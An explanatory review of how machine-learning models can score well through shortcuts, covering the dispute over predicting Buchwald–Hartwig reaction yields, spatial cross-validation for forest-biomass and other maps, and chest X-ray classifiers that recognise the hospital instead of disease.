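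### The Princeton group's reply

Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues (2018), in *Response to Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”*, accepted that many representations would do well on a random split. They first shuffled the yields among the reactions as a control and retrained the forest, and the cross-validated R² fell to −0.01. This shows that the inputs are related to the yields, but it doesn't answer the objection, because shuffling also breaks the link between a yield and the names of the chemicals, so a model trained on random numbers would fail in the same way.

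Their better argument was about additives missing from the training data. The third plate had been a poor test because six of its eight additives gave close to average yields, so a model could do well by predicting the same average effect for any unknown additive. For additive 16, which lowers yields somewhat, the descriptor model had an R² of 0.90 and the one-hot model 0.31.

Chuang and Keiser had also held out the second plate, where the descriptor model's R² was 0.19. Estrada and colleagues pointed out that this plate held all four of the additives that severely poison the reaction, so the forest had trained on no examples of a poison. When they swapped one poison for an average additive from the training data, the R² rose to 0.64. The one-hot model reached only 0.19 on the same test.

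They then made 14 versions of this test by moving one, two or three of the four poisons into the training data in every possible way (4 + 6 + 4). In the comparison below, only the information about the additive changes:

| Information about the additive | Mean R² on 14 held-out tests | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical descriptors | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| None | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Random numbers | 0.47 | 0.15 |
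| One-hot encoding | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The descriptors improved predictions, so Estrada and colleagues did show that the descriptors carry some information about new additives. But a model given only the halide, ligand and base already had an R² of 0.54. Random numbers did worse than leaving the additive out, probably because they make a new additive look similar to unrelated known ones. The 14 tests also reuse the same 22 additives and the same four poisons, so they are much weaker evidence than 14 independent tests.

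In other tests, the group ranked the additives by average yield, kept the highest and lowest in the training data, and divided the other 20 among four test sets. The mean R² was 0.69 with descriptors and 0.61 with one-hot encoding. The group prefers this design because the training and test data cover a similar range of chemistry. However, nobody can rank a new additive by yield before running the reactions. The ranked tests estimate performance on additives whose effects lie within the known range. The 0.19 is more relevant to a chemist whose new additive might be the first strong poison.

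### The group's own second look

Three years later the Princeton group tested its model more strictly. In *Predicting Reaction Yields via Supervised Learning*, Żurański, Martinez Alvarado and colleagues (2021) held out all the reactions of one additive at a time and tuned their models by nested cross-validation. They compared seven algorithms with two baselines. One was a random forest trained on random numbers, and the other was the average yield of the training reactions that had the same halide, ligand and base.

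Only the random forest with chemical descriptors significantly beat both baselines. It improved on random numbers by 2% to 6%, which Żurański and colleagues judged too little to make the model more useful for prediction. Its error ranged from 5 to 25 percentage points of yield, depending on the additive.

They ran the same comparison on 740 reactions that replace a group on an alcohol with fluorine, leaving out each of 37 alcohols in turn. They found no significant difference between any of the algorithms and the baselines, and the random forest's error ranged from 9 to 41 points. They suggest that 37 alcohols are too few to represent a family that is much more varied.

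The group also replaced the descriptors of one type of chemical at a time with random numbers. Only replacing the additive's descriptors made a significant difference. Every halide, ligand and base still appeared in the training data, and for these chemicals real descriptors worked no better than arbitrary labels, as expected from the arithmetic above.

The additive's descriptors did contain a small amount of real information. Predicted yields rose sharply where one descriptor passed a certain value, and that value roughly separated isoxazoles with a hydrogen atom at a particular carbon from those without. This suggested that the hydrogen lets palladium rearrange the isoxazole into a product that harms the reaction. The group tested the expected product of one such rearrangement, which severely inhibited the reaction. A descriptor can evidently help identify a mechanism without improving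 predictions much.

### A second reaction gives the same result

The same problem appeared in another dataset. Zahrt, Henle and Denmark (2020), in *Cautionary Guidelines for Machine Learning Studies with Combinatorial Datasets*, reanalysed 1,075 reactions from their laboratory at the University of Illinois. These combined 43 catalysts with 5 imines and 5 thiols, the two reactants. The models predicted how strongly each catalyst favours one of two mirror-image products.

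They split the reactions in two ways, each time training on 384 and testing on the other 691. The first split was random, so even a single catalyst had only about a 0.012% chance of being absent from the training data. For the second, they trained on 24 catalysts and 16 pairs of ingredients, so every test reaction contained at least one chemical that was new to the model. For each split, they compared three kinds of chemical descriptor with random numbers and one-hot encoding.

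Under the random split, none of the three chemical descriptors did significantly better than random numbers. When the test chemicals were held out of training, all three did significantly better than both controls. The best of them records how much of the space around a catalyst its various shapes fill on average. The random split alone would therefore not have shown whether any descriptor helped or which was best.

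The random-number models got some of the held-out reactions right because most of those reactions still contained a chemical from the training data. Of the 691 held-out reactions, 304 combined a new catalyst with a known pair of ingredients, 216 combined a known catalyst with a new pair, and 171 combined a new catalyst with a new pair. Because the training pairs used four imines and four thiols, only 19 reactions contained no familiar chemical. On these, both controls failed completely, while the descriptor models were more accurate. All 19 use the same imine and thiol, so they provide little evidence about new ingredients in general. Zahrt and colleagues recommend including such wholly new reactions in the test data and dividing the data in several ways, in case one division gives a good result by chance.

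### Negative controls as a general method

In *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning*, Chuang and Keiser warn more broadly that learning algorithms readily exploit confounding variables and quirks of an experiment. They say researchers should therefore design controls to try to show that a model's accuracy has the wrong source. The idea comes from laboratory science, where a researcher repeats a successful experiment without its key ingredient to check that the ingredient was responsible for the result.

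The dispute over yields produced several controls of this kind. They differ in what they remove, so a score that survives means something different in each case:

| Control | What it removes | Meaning if the score hardly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole analysis | Any link between features and labels | Information about the test labels is leaking into the model |
| Give each chemical random numbers or a one-hot code | Chemical properties, but not identity | Identity alone can account for the score |
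| Give random numbers to one type of chemical only | The properties of that type | The score does not depend on those properties |
| Average the known results for the same conditions | The learned model | The model adds little to a simple average |

If the researchers in the brain-scan study had shuffled the labels and repeated their search for words and brain locations, the accuracy would probably have stayed well above 50%, exposing the error. Shuffling the labels revealed no problem with the yield model, whose score did not depend on that kind of leak.

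The original model may still use chemistry even if the score stays as high when random numbers replace the descriptors. One forest can score 0.92 by using chemical properties and another by only recognising which chemicals are present, and a random split cannot distinguish them. The control is more informative when the test data contain new chemicals, because recognising chemicals from the training data no longer helps. Any remaining advantage of the descriptors over random numbers must then come from the chemical information they contain.

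### How hard a held-out test really is

A test can be easy even when a whole group is held out. Materials scientists have studied this in most detail, partly because their databases contain many near-variants of the same compounds. In 2018 Meredig and colleagues proposed leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation for superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. An algorithm sorts the materials into clusters by similarity, and each cluster serves once as the test set. *Clustering Superconductors Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the method was motivated by the unrealistically high scores that ordinary cross-validation gives on highly clustered data.

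*Closed-loop machine learning for discovery of novel superconductors* (2022) compared the two methods using a model that classified about 16,300 materials into three ranges of critical temperature. When whole clusters were left out of training, the model overfitted severely, and its test accuracy varied much more between clusters.

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) found in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* that many other held-out tests are surprisingly easy. They ran more than 700 tests on three large databases of calculated material properties. Each test left out every material with a certain feature, such as a chemical element, a column of the periodic table or a type of crystal symmetry. The main task was to predict formation energy, which measures how stable a compound is relative to its elements.

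In tests on one database that each excluded all compounds of one element from training, a neural network that represents crystals as graphs had an R² above 0.95 in 85% of cases. A much simpler model built from decision trees did so in 68%. Both models received basic facts about each element, such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table. These facts placed most missing elements among known neighbours, so the models were interpolating even though the element was absent from training.

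Splitting the data by symmetry separated the training and test crystals even less. A slight distortion can move a cubic crystal into a different symmetry class, so removing all cubic crystals from the training data leaves many near-copies behind. When Li and colleagues left out one detailed symmetry class at a time, the graph network's R² was above 0.95 in every test.

The hard cases were mostly compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. For hydrogen and fluorine, R² could be negative. According to an analysis of the features, these failures arose mainly because the chemistry of these elements differs too much from that of others. In the hard tests, most held-out materials lay outside the region that the training data covered, and more data or longer training improved the predictions little or even made them worse.

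The ranking of the models also changed. A random forest that was among the weakest on a random split came first or second when hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen was missing from the training data. A language model that did well on the random split was the worst in most of the missing-element tests. It processes an element's symbol as text, so a missing element is just an unfamiliar symbol, much like a new additive in one-hot encoding.

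A held-out test therefore needs a check of where the test cases lie relative to the training data. In the yield dispute, however, additives with similar descriptors can have very different effects. Ahneman and colleagues had warned of such "activity cliffs", where a modest change in structure sharply alters a reaction's outcome. A check based on feature distance can miss these cliffs, because only measured yields reveal them.

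### Predicting yields for unfamiliar molecules

The Princeton dataset has become a standard benchmark. *Reaction classification and yield prediction using the differential reaction fingerprint DRFP* describes its usual form as ten random splits and four tests on unseen additives. Later models have reached an R² above 0.97 on random splits, but when Voinarovska and colleagues grouped the same reactions into 14 clusters and left out one at a time, R² ranged from 0.36 to 0.98. It tended to be lowest for clusters whose average yield was far from that of the whole dataset. When they left out one halide at a time, predictions were worse for the less reactive chlorides.

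Performance falls much further outside such designed experiments. The same review cites a neural network with an R² of 0.957 on the Princeton data and 0.049 on reactions from the laboratory notebooks of AstraZeneca, a drug company. The benchmark that included amide couplings, another common reaction in drug chemistry, tested models on a varied collection of them. Every model had an R² below 0.474, the lowest score of any trained model on the Princeton data.

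Some of this drop comes from noisier yield data rather than from shortcuts. Voinarovska and colleagues compared repeated reports of the same reaction in large general databases and found that the yields had a standard deviation of around 16 percentage points. This variation limits how accurately any model can predict individual yields. The Princeton yields all came from one robot and one measuring method, which makes them easier to predict even for a model that has learned real chemistry.

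General chemical knowledge does not reliably predict the effect of an unfamiliar additive either. *Crucible* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in chemistry, includes a question about a single Buchwald–Hartwig reaction with an aryl chloride and an isoxazole additive. An agent running the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro estimated a yield of 80% to 95% because the catalyst generally works well with aryl chlorides. It considered that the additive might have stopped the reaction but kept its estimate, which was wrong. One case does not measure what agents can do, but the error resembles that of a model that treats every unknown additive as average.

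Recent work has had more success by adding data from the new conditions. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Prediction of Buchwald-Hartwig Reactions* combines published data with new experiments and reports substantially better predictions for unfamiliar substrates and conditions. It also reports laboratory tests of the models' recommendations.

Souza, Ricke and colleagues asked in 2025 how much new data such an extension needs. They studied a nickel-catalysed reaction that joins aryl bromides to alkyl bromides, starting with 8 aryl bromides and a list of 2,776 alkyl bromides. In each round they chose 12 alkyl bromides, ran them with all 8 aryl bromides, and retrained a random forest. They trained one version of the forest on alkyl bromides picked at random and the other on alkyl bromides picked by active learning, which selects the experiments whose outcomes the model predicts with the least certainty.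 They measured uncertainty by how much the individual trees' predictions differed.

Souza and colleagues tested both versions on four aryl bromides from other parts of the chemical range. Errors were higher than on the original eight, but active learning improved with each round and did consistently better than random choice. After four rounds, its R² was close to its R² on the original eight. When they added reactions of the new aryl bromides to the training data, accuracy on those bromides improved significantly. The gains levelled off after about 20 alkyl bromides, or roughly 20 reactions for each new aryl bromide.

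## A forest biomass map accurate only near its sample plots

Climate scientists use maps of forest biomass, the dry weight of the trees standing on each hectare, to estimate how much carbon tropical forests store and how much deforestation releases. Two widely used maps show nearly opposite patterns across central Africa, although the models behind both scored well in validation. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) blamed the way such models are validated. They followed the usual mapping method with an exceptionally large set of field measurements. Their model predicted biomass fairly well close to measured plots but not at all 100 km away.

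Like the reaction-yield models, the biomass model could score well by matching test cases to similar training cases, here nearby pixels. But a map-maker may reasonably want a model to fill in the space between neighbouring plots, so researchers have disagreed about which test is right.

### Biomass from satellite images and climate

The measurements came from 191,563 forest plots in 113 logging concessions across five countries, where foresters had recorded 11.8 million trees. Ploton and colleagues converted these records into biomass and averaged them over 59,857 one-kilometre-square pixels. They dropped pixels with sparse or disturbed forest and pixels with fewer than three plots, which left 28,225. Biomass in the remaining pixels averaged 296 tonnes per hectare and ranged from 49 to 678.

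The random forest used 36 variables for each pixel. Nine came from MODIS, a satellite instrument that measures reflected light, and 27 described climate, terrain and soil. All 36 are indirect indicators of biomass. Reflected light hardly changes as biomass increases above about 100 tonnes per hectare, and climate's influence on biomass is either weak or varies from place to place.

Even so, random ten-fold cross-validation gave an R² of 0.53, suggesting that the model explained more than half of the variation in biomass. The root-mean-square error was 56.5 tonnes per hectare, or 19% of the average biomass. Ploton and colleagues calculate R² as the squared correlation between predicted and observed values, so it cannot be negative.

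### Spatial autocorrelation and the variogram

Places close together tend to be alike, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. They measure it with a variogram. For each distance h, they take all N(h) pairs of points about that far apart and calculate

γ(h) = [sum of (zᵢ − zⱼ)² over the pairs] / 2N(h)

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the biomass values at the two points. If neighbours are alike, γ is small at short distances. It grows with h and levels off once the two points in a pair are no more alike than two points picked at random. The distance at which it levels off is the range of the autocorrelation. For biomass the range was about 120 km, and for the satellite, climate and terrain variables it was roughly 250 to 500 km.

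The plots lie in dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them, so a random split gives almost every test pixel close neighbours in the training data. If a pixel has five sampled pixels around it, the chance that ten-fold cross-validation puts all five in the same fold as that pixel is about 1 in 100,000. The clustering also means that there are far fewer than 28,225 independent groups.

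### How climate variables reveal a location

A random forest can identify a pixel's rough location without being given its coordinates. Temperature and rainfall both change gradually across the region, so a particular combination of the two may occur in only a few places. A decision tree can therefore isolate one patch of forest with a few thresholds and predict biomass from the training pixels there. This works for a test pixel in the same patch even if neither climate nor reflected light has anything to do with its biomass.

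To check this, Ploton and colleagues trained a second random forest on latitude and longitude alone, and it predicted biomass about as well as the full model. They also predicted each pixel's coordinates from the 36 variables. With only 500 training pixels, the error was about 25 km, well within the 120 km over which biomass is correlated.

They repeated the first check on a published global map of soil nematodes, which are tiny worms. The original model used 73 variables and had an R² of 0.86 under random cross-validation. A model using only coordinates had an R² of 0.80. The original model's high score is therefore poor evidence for any particular environmental explanation. Soil and climate may still be important to nematodes, since both vary with location and this could be why coordinates predict so well.

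### Moving the test pixels away from the training data

Location and environment come apart when the test pixels are far from the training pixels. Spatial cross-validation achieves this by holding out whole areas. Ploton and colleagues grouped the pixels into 44 clusters, each at most 150 km across, and left out one cluster at a time:

| Model and test | R² | Error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
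| Random forest, random ten-fold | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Random forest, 44 spatial clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the training mean | n/a | 82 |

In the spatial test, the random forest's squared error was only about 11% lower than if it had always predicted the mean. Even this overstates the model's accuracy, because a pixel at the edge of one cluster can lie close to training pixels in the next.

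Buffered leave-one-out cross-validation sets the minimum distance between test and training pixels. The analyst picks one test pixel, removes every training pixel within a chosen radius, trains the model on the rest and predicts the test pixel. Ploton and colleagues did this for 1,000 pixels at each of 16 radii from 0 to 150 km, which took 16,000 training runs. With no buffer, R² averaged 0.50. At 50 km it was about 0.15, and beyond 100 km it was practically zero.

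The random forest trained only on coordinates lost accuracy in almost the same way. If the full model had learned how climate affects biomass, it should have kept an advantage at 100 km, where knowing the location no longer helps much. But its error there was no lower than if it had always predicted the mean.

A buffer can also lower the score for reasons other than distance. It may remove the only training pixels with conditions like those at the test pixel, which forces the model to extrapolate. Ploton and colleagues therefore discarded any test pixel whose conditions fell outside the range of the training data left after applying the largest buffer. A buffer also leaves less training data. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) describes a control that removes the same number of training sites at random and compares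 the two drops in score.

The standard diagnostic check found no problem with the biomass model. Analysts often look for spatial autocorrelation in the residuals, the differences between observed and predicted values, because neighbouring errors in the same direction suggest that the model lacks an important variable. The residuals from random cross-validation had no spatial pattern because the model had used nearby training pixels to reproduce the spatial pattern of biomass in its predictions. The check therefore could not show how the model would perform where there were no training pixels nearby.

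Ploton and colleagues argue that published biomass maps are probably no better than simple interpolation between the measurements, but they do not claim that the maps are wrong. They allow that other ways of using MODIS data might work better.

Global biodiversity models have a similar weakness. In *Actionable biodiversity monitoring hinges on representative data and model design*, Nyström, Smith and colleagues compared two models of local species diversity using 25,987 sites from 681 field studies. When they split the data by site, the correlation between predictions and observations was 0.44 for the more detailed model and 0.16 for the simpler one. When they held out whole studies, it was 0.16 for both. The more detailed model was better only for places and species groups like those already in the data.

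### The case against spatial cross-validation

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, reject the idea that test points must be far from training points. For them, the accuracy of a map is a property of a fixed set of N cells:

RMSE = √[(1/N) × sum of (predicted − true)² over all N cells]

Nobody can measure every cell, but an analyst who can reach a random selection of them can estimate this number as a pollster estimates a vote. The method requires a probability sample, in which every cell has a known, non-zero chance of selection. In the simplest version, each cell has the same chance, and the analyst applies the formula to the sampled cells alone. Some of these cells will be next to training plots, as they should be, because part of the map is. Statisticians call this design-based validation, and it gives sound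 estimates without assumptions about spatial autocorrelation because random selection makes the test cells representative.

To compare this with cross-validation, Wadoux and colleagues needed a region where they knew the true error. They took a published biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km rectangle in the Amazon basin and treated its values as the truth. They then drew 500 training cells, trained a random forest on 28 variables, and compared each estimate of its error with the actual error over the whole rectangle. They did this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the training cells:

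| Way of estimating the error | Training cells on a regular grid or chosen at random | Training cells in clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random sample of 500 cells | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Random cross-validation | Nearly unbiased | Too optimistic |
| Spatial clusters | Too pessimistic | Too pessimistic |
| Buffered leave-one-out | Far too pessimistic | Far too pessimistic |

The buffered test measured the model's error at distances that hardly ever occur on the map, which helps to explain the last row. The buffer had a radius of 350 km, slightly more than the range of the autocorrelation. But with 500 random cells in a rectangle of this size, a typical point on the map is only about 28 km from the nearest one.

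Wadoux and colleagues argue that when spatial cross-validation separates test points far enough from the training data to make them independent, it inevitably withholds conditions the model needs to have seen. They recommend collecting a new probability sample wherever possible. Without one, random cross-validation may come close to the true accuracy if the training data are well spread, but nobody can verify this from the training data alone.

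The experiment cannot show whether satellite and climate data predict the biomass of real forests, which limits it as a reply to Ploton and colleagues. Its Amazon "truth" was the output of a model that had used MODIS data, and it was one of the two maps whose validation they had questioned. The map serves well for comparing ways to estimate a known error, which was its purpose.

### Average error and skill in new places

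Ploton's plots are strongly clustered, and Wadoux and colleagues also found random cross-validation too optimistic for clustered data. The disagreement is largely about what to measure. Wadoux and colleagues want the average error over one particular map, while the buffered test measures how well the model predicts at a chosen distance from any plot.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the biomass model has an error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare near the plots and 82 everywhere else. If 90% of the map is near a plot, the error over the whole map is 59.5, close to the random cross-validation figure. If only 40% is near a plot, the error is about 73. To get the right average from either kind of cross-validation, the analyst also needs to know how much of the map lies at each distance from the plots. Ploton and colleagues similarly used their results to map the expected R² at each pixel, given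 its distance from the nearest data.

A low average error on the present map would not show that the model works in another region or a future climate, because a probability sample of that map contains no cells from either. *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026) makes this point about models that judge which ground a farm vehicle can cross. Wadoux objects that spatial tests score a model only where training data are absent, but a machine sent to a new site works under those conditions.

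### Matching the test distances to the map

Between a well-sampled map and an entirely new region there are many intermediate cases. Milà and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour distance matching for these in 2022. The method makes the distances between test and training points during cross-validation resemble the distances between the map's cells and the sample points. Their version left out one point at a time, which was too slow for large datasets. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, adapted it to a small number of folds:

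1. For every cell of the map, find the distance to the nearest sample point. Let G(r) be the share of these distances that are no greater than r.
2. Test whether the sample points are closer to one another than the map's cells are to the sample points. If they are not, use ordinary random folds.
3. If they are, group the sample points into clusters in up to 100 ways, from a few large clusters to many small ones, and combine the clusters into folds each time.
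4. For each set of folds, find the distance from every test point to its nearest training point, and let G*(r) be the share no greater than r.
5. Choose the folds with the smallest W, the area between the curves G and G*.

Larger clusters produce longer test distances, so the procedure can imitate either random or spatial cross-validation, as the map requires. Linnenbrink and colleagues tested it on a simulated map of the Iberian Peninsula with 100 sample points in five arrangements. The error estimates were reasonably reliable in all five, but less so when W was larger. For 4,000 strongly clustered points, the new version reduced the computing time from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes.

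Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, then repeated Wadoux's Amazon experiment and added two arrangements of training points, one that missed some areas and one with all the points outside the region to be mapped. Distance matching gave reliable estimates in every arrangement except the last, where every kind of cross-validation was too optimistic, including the spatial kind that Wadoux and colleagues had found too pessimistic. Spatial cross-validation can therefore err in either direction, depending on how far the map extends beyond the data.

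### The area of applicability

When part of a map is unlike anything in the training data, an analyst can leave that part out. Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed a rule for this in *Predicting into unknown space?* (2020). They rescale the model's input variables, give more weight to the important ones, and measure how far each new location is from the most similar training point. Dividing this distance by the average distance between training points gives a dissimilarity index:

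DI = distance to the most similar training point / average distance between training points

They calculate the same index for the training data to set a limit. *waywiser* (2023), which describes software for checking spatial models, gives the limit as the 75th percentile of the training values plus 1.5 times the gap between their 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles were 0.2 and 0.6, the limit would be 1.2. Locations below the limit form the area of applicability, where the cross-validated error should hold on average.

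The choice of folds affects both the score and the limit that sets the area of applicability. Under random cross-validation, each test point has very similar training points, so the limit is low and the area is small. In the 2026 Amazon simulations, random cross-validation gave a good score, but that score applied to only a limited part of the map. The cross-validated error was closer to the true error when the two were compared only within the area of applicability.

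A low dissimilarity index does not guarantee a good prediction, because the index compares places only on the variables the model has. If biomass depends on something missing from the data, such as past logging, two places can have similar values for those variables but different biomass. In Ploton's buffered test, all the test pixels had conditions within the range of the training data, yet the model had no skill at 100 km.

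These methods may all fail when the places to be mapped differ too much from the sample. *On the use of adversarial validation for quantifying dissimilarity* (2024) measures that difference and reports that no form of cross-validation was accurate when the dissimilarity reached 90% or more.

### When the sample favours certain conditions

Field teams often prefer some kinds of place to others, and matching distances does not correct for this. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, simulated samples that were clustered in space and samples that favoured one end of an environmental gradient. Distance matching removed the bias for the clustered samples but not for the others. They had more success with importance-weighted cross-validation, described earlier, using weights based on both distance and environment.

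They also applied their method to a map of nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, across Germany. Half of the 503 monitoring stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where pollution is harder to predict. The weighted error estimates were typically 15% to 35% lower than the unweighted ones, which suggests that ordinary cross-validation had made the map look worse than it was. But nobody knows the true error here, and the weights reduced the effective sample size to 63 stations.

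For a test with known answers, Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, used five European regions where farmers declare the crop on every parcel. They imitated the habits of field teams, such as skipping small parcels or working only in a pilot district, and trained models on 1,000 parcels chosen in this way. They scored the models by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and averages over the classes, with 1 as a perfect score. For the habit that caused the most trouble in each region, the average overestimate of the score was:

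| Region | Random folds | Random 5 km blocks | Distance matching | Importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaucluse | 0.170 | 0.166 | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| Goriška | 0.192 | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.058 |
| Bouches-du-Rhône | 0.111 | 0.031 | −0.035 | −0.032 |
| Hérault | 0.119 | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.010 |
| Osnabrück | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.004 |

In Goriška and Hérault the teams favoured large parcels. Small parcels were harder for the model and could be right beside the large ones, so separating the folds by distance made little difference. In Vaucluse all but a few labels came from a pilot district, so no way of splitting them could properly test the model on the rest of the region. Zaytar and colleagues chose regions where they expected large gaps, so typical errors may be smaller. Selecting parcels near roads or villages, for instance, caused almost no bias.

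They then examined data from Kenya, where a team had photographed fields from the road with helmet-mounted cameras. Each photograph supplied two labels, "crop" for the field and "not crop" for the camera's position. Every "not crop" label was therefore on a road, although trees cover 44% of the region. A classifier could do well on such data by recognising roads. The trained classifier scored 0.93 on random folds and 0.76 on 5 km blocks. A weighted method that also uses the model's predictions at unlabelled points estimated the score for the whole region at 0.61, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.82.

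The interval is wide because the 2,478 labels had an effective sample size of only 20. The effective sample size for weights w is (sum of w)² / (sum of w²), which falls when a few labels have most of the weight. Weighting can make better use of the few labels from under-sampled conditions, but it cannot make up for missing labels.

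## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

Chest X-rays differ between hospitals in contrast, framing and the small markers that technicians place on the patient. A neural network can use these differences to recognise where an image came from, much as the forest biomass model could infer a pixel's location from its climate. If one hospital has many more ill patients than another, the network can then predict illness from the hospital, without finding any sign of it in the lungs.

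Researchers have found this in networks for detecting pneumonia and, in a more extreme form, in networks for detecting COVID-19.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems:

| Hospital system | X-rays | Patients | X-rays with pneumonia |
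|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. All the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels differed too, because the software that processed Mount Sinai's radiology reports marked pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only called it possible.

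The team trained convolutional neural networks, which build up a prediction from local patterns in an image, on data from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They put all of a patient's images on the same side of the split and kept the Indiana images for testing. The AUCs were:

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
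| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals looked far better than the others on the pooled test. Within each hospital, though, it did about as well as the network trained only on that hospital's data.

The hospitals' different pneumonia rates account for the high score, because AUC compares pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. Across the two hospitals, about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others from NIH. In about 73% of the pairs, therefore, the ill patient was at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at NIH, and knowing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. Both images came from Mount Sinai in 18.4% of pairs and from NIH in 6.8%. In the last 1.7%, the ill patient was at NIH and the healthy one at Mount Sinai. If the network scored every Mount Sinai image above every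 NIH image, and ranked pairs from the same hospital as well as it actually did, its pooled AUC would be

0.731 × 1 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 + 0.017 × 0 ≈ 0.929

This is almost exactly the observed 0.931. Zech and colleagues also achieved an AUC of 0.861 by ignoring the images and ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate.

The AUC of the network trained on both hospitals fell to 0.815 in Indiana (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885). That was still higher than the AUC of either single-hospital network there, so pooling the data may have helped somewhat even though it made the internal score misleading. The comparison is uncertain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

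### How easily a network can name the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system each X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital system without it. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

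The same shortcut can exist inside a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of the 6,254 test images came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed the differences between the images only when they inspected them manually.

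To test whether unequal disease rates caused the misleading scores, the team drew five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of every cohort overall, but the split between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on pooled test | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
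| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The internal score rose as the difference between the rates grew. The decline in Indiana is less certain because the intervals for the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819) and the worst one (0.552 to 0.730) overlap.

### Why training favours the source

Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 images, and a genuine sign of disease in the lungs gives the right answer for 80% of patients everywhere. A network could also go by the hospital and call everyone at hospital A ill and everyone at hospital B healthy:

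| Ill at hospital A | Ill at hospital B | Accuracy from hospital alone | Accuracy from lung sign alone | Better guide when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% | Lung sign |
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 80% | Lung sign |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 80% | Hospital |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 80% | Hospital |

If 90% of patients at hospital A and 10% at hospital B are ill, a classifier that predicts illness from the hospital alone is right for 1,800 of the 2,000 patients. But it makes the same prediction for every patient at a given hospital. At a third hospital whose images looked like B's, it would miss every ill patient.

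When an X-ray's pixels show which hospital it came from and the hospital predicts the label, a network can reduce its training error by recognising the hospital. A random split leaves roughly the same disease rates at each hospital in the training and test data, so the shortcut works equally well in both. Splitting by patient has the same problem. Holding out a whole hospital avoids it, but if all the ill patients come from one hospital, holding that hospital out leaves no ill patients to train on.

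Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues give a general account of such failures in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They trained a simple network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but no better than guessing when the positions changed. It had learned to use the objects' positions rather than their shapes. A network that counted white pixels would also have passed the first test, because the moons were smaller.

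Geirhos and colleagues trace the preference for shortcuts partly to the training method. The most common loss function does little to make a network keep learning once it has found a simple feature that predicts the label, and the usual optimisation methods favour simple functions. More data rarely help, since large datasets tend to contain the same biases. The model's design can matter more. A convolutional network could not have used the location shortcut, because it detects the same patterns everywhere in a picture.

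### COVID-19 images from separate collections

Early in the pandemic, few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available. Many research groups took their COVID-positive images from a public repository of images copied from scientific papers and websites, and their COVID-negative images from older hospital collections. An image's source therefore matched its diagnosis perfectly, as in the last row of the table above.

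DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated this set-up in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) by combining 408 X-rays of 262 COVID-19 patients from the repository with the 112,120 NIH images. Their networks did very well on held-out images from the same two sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

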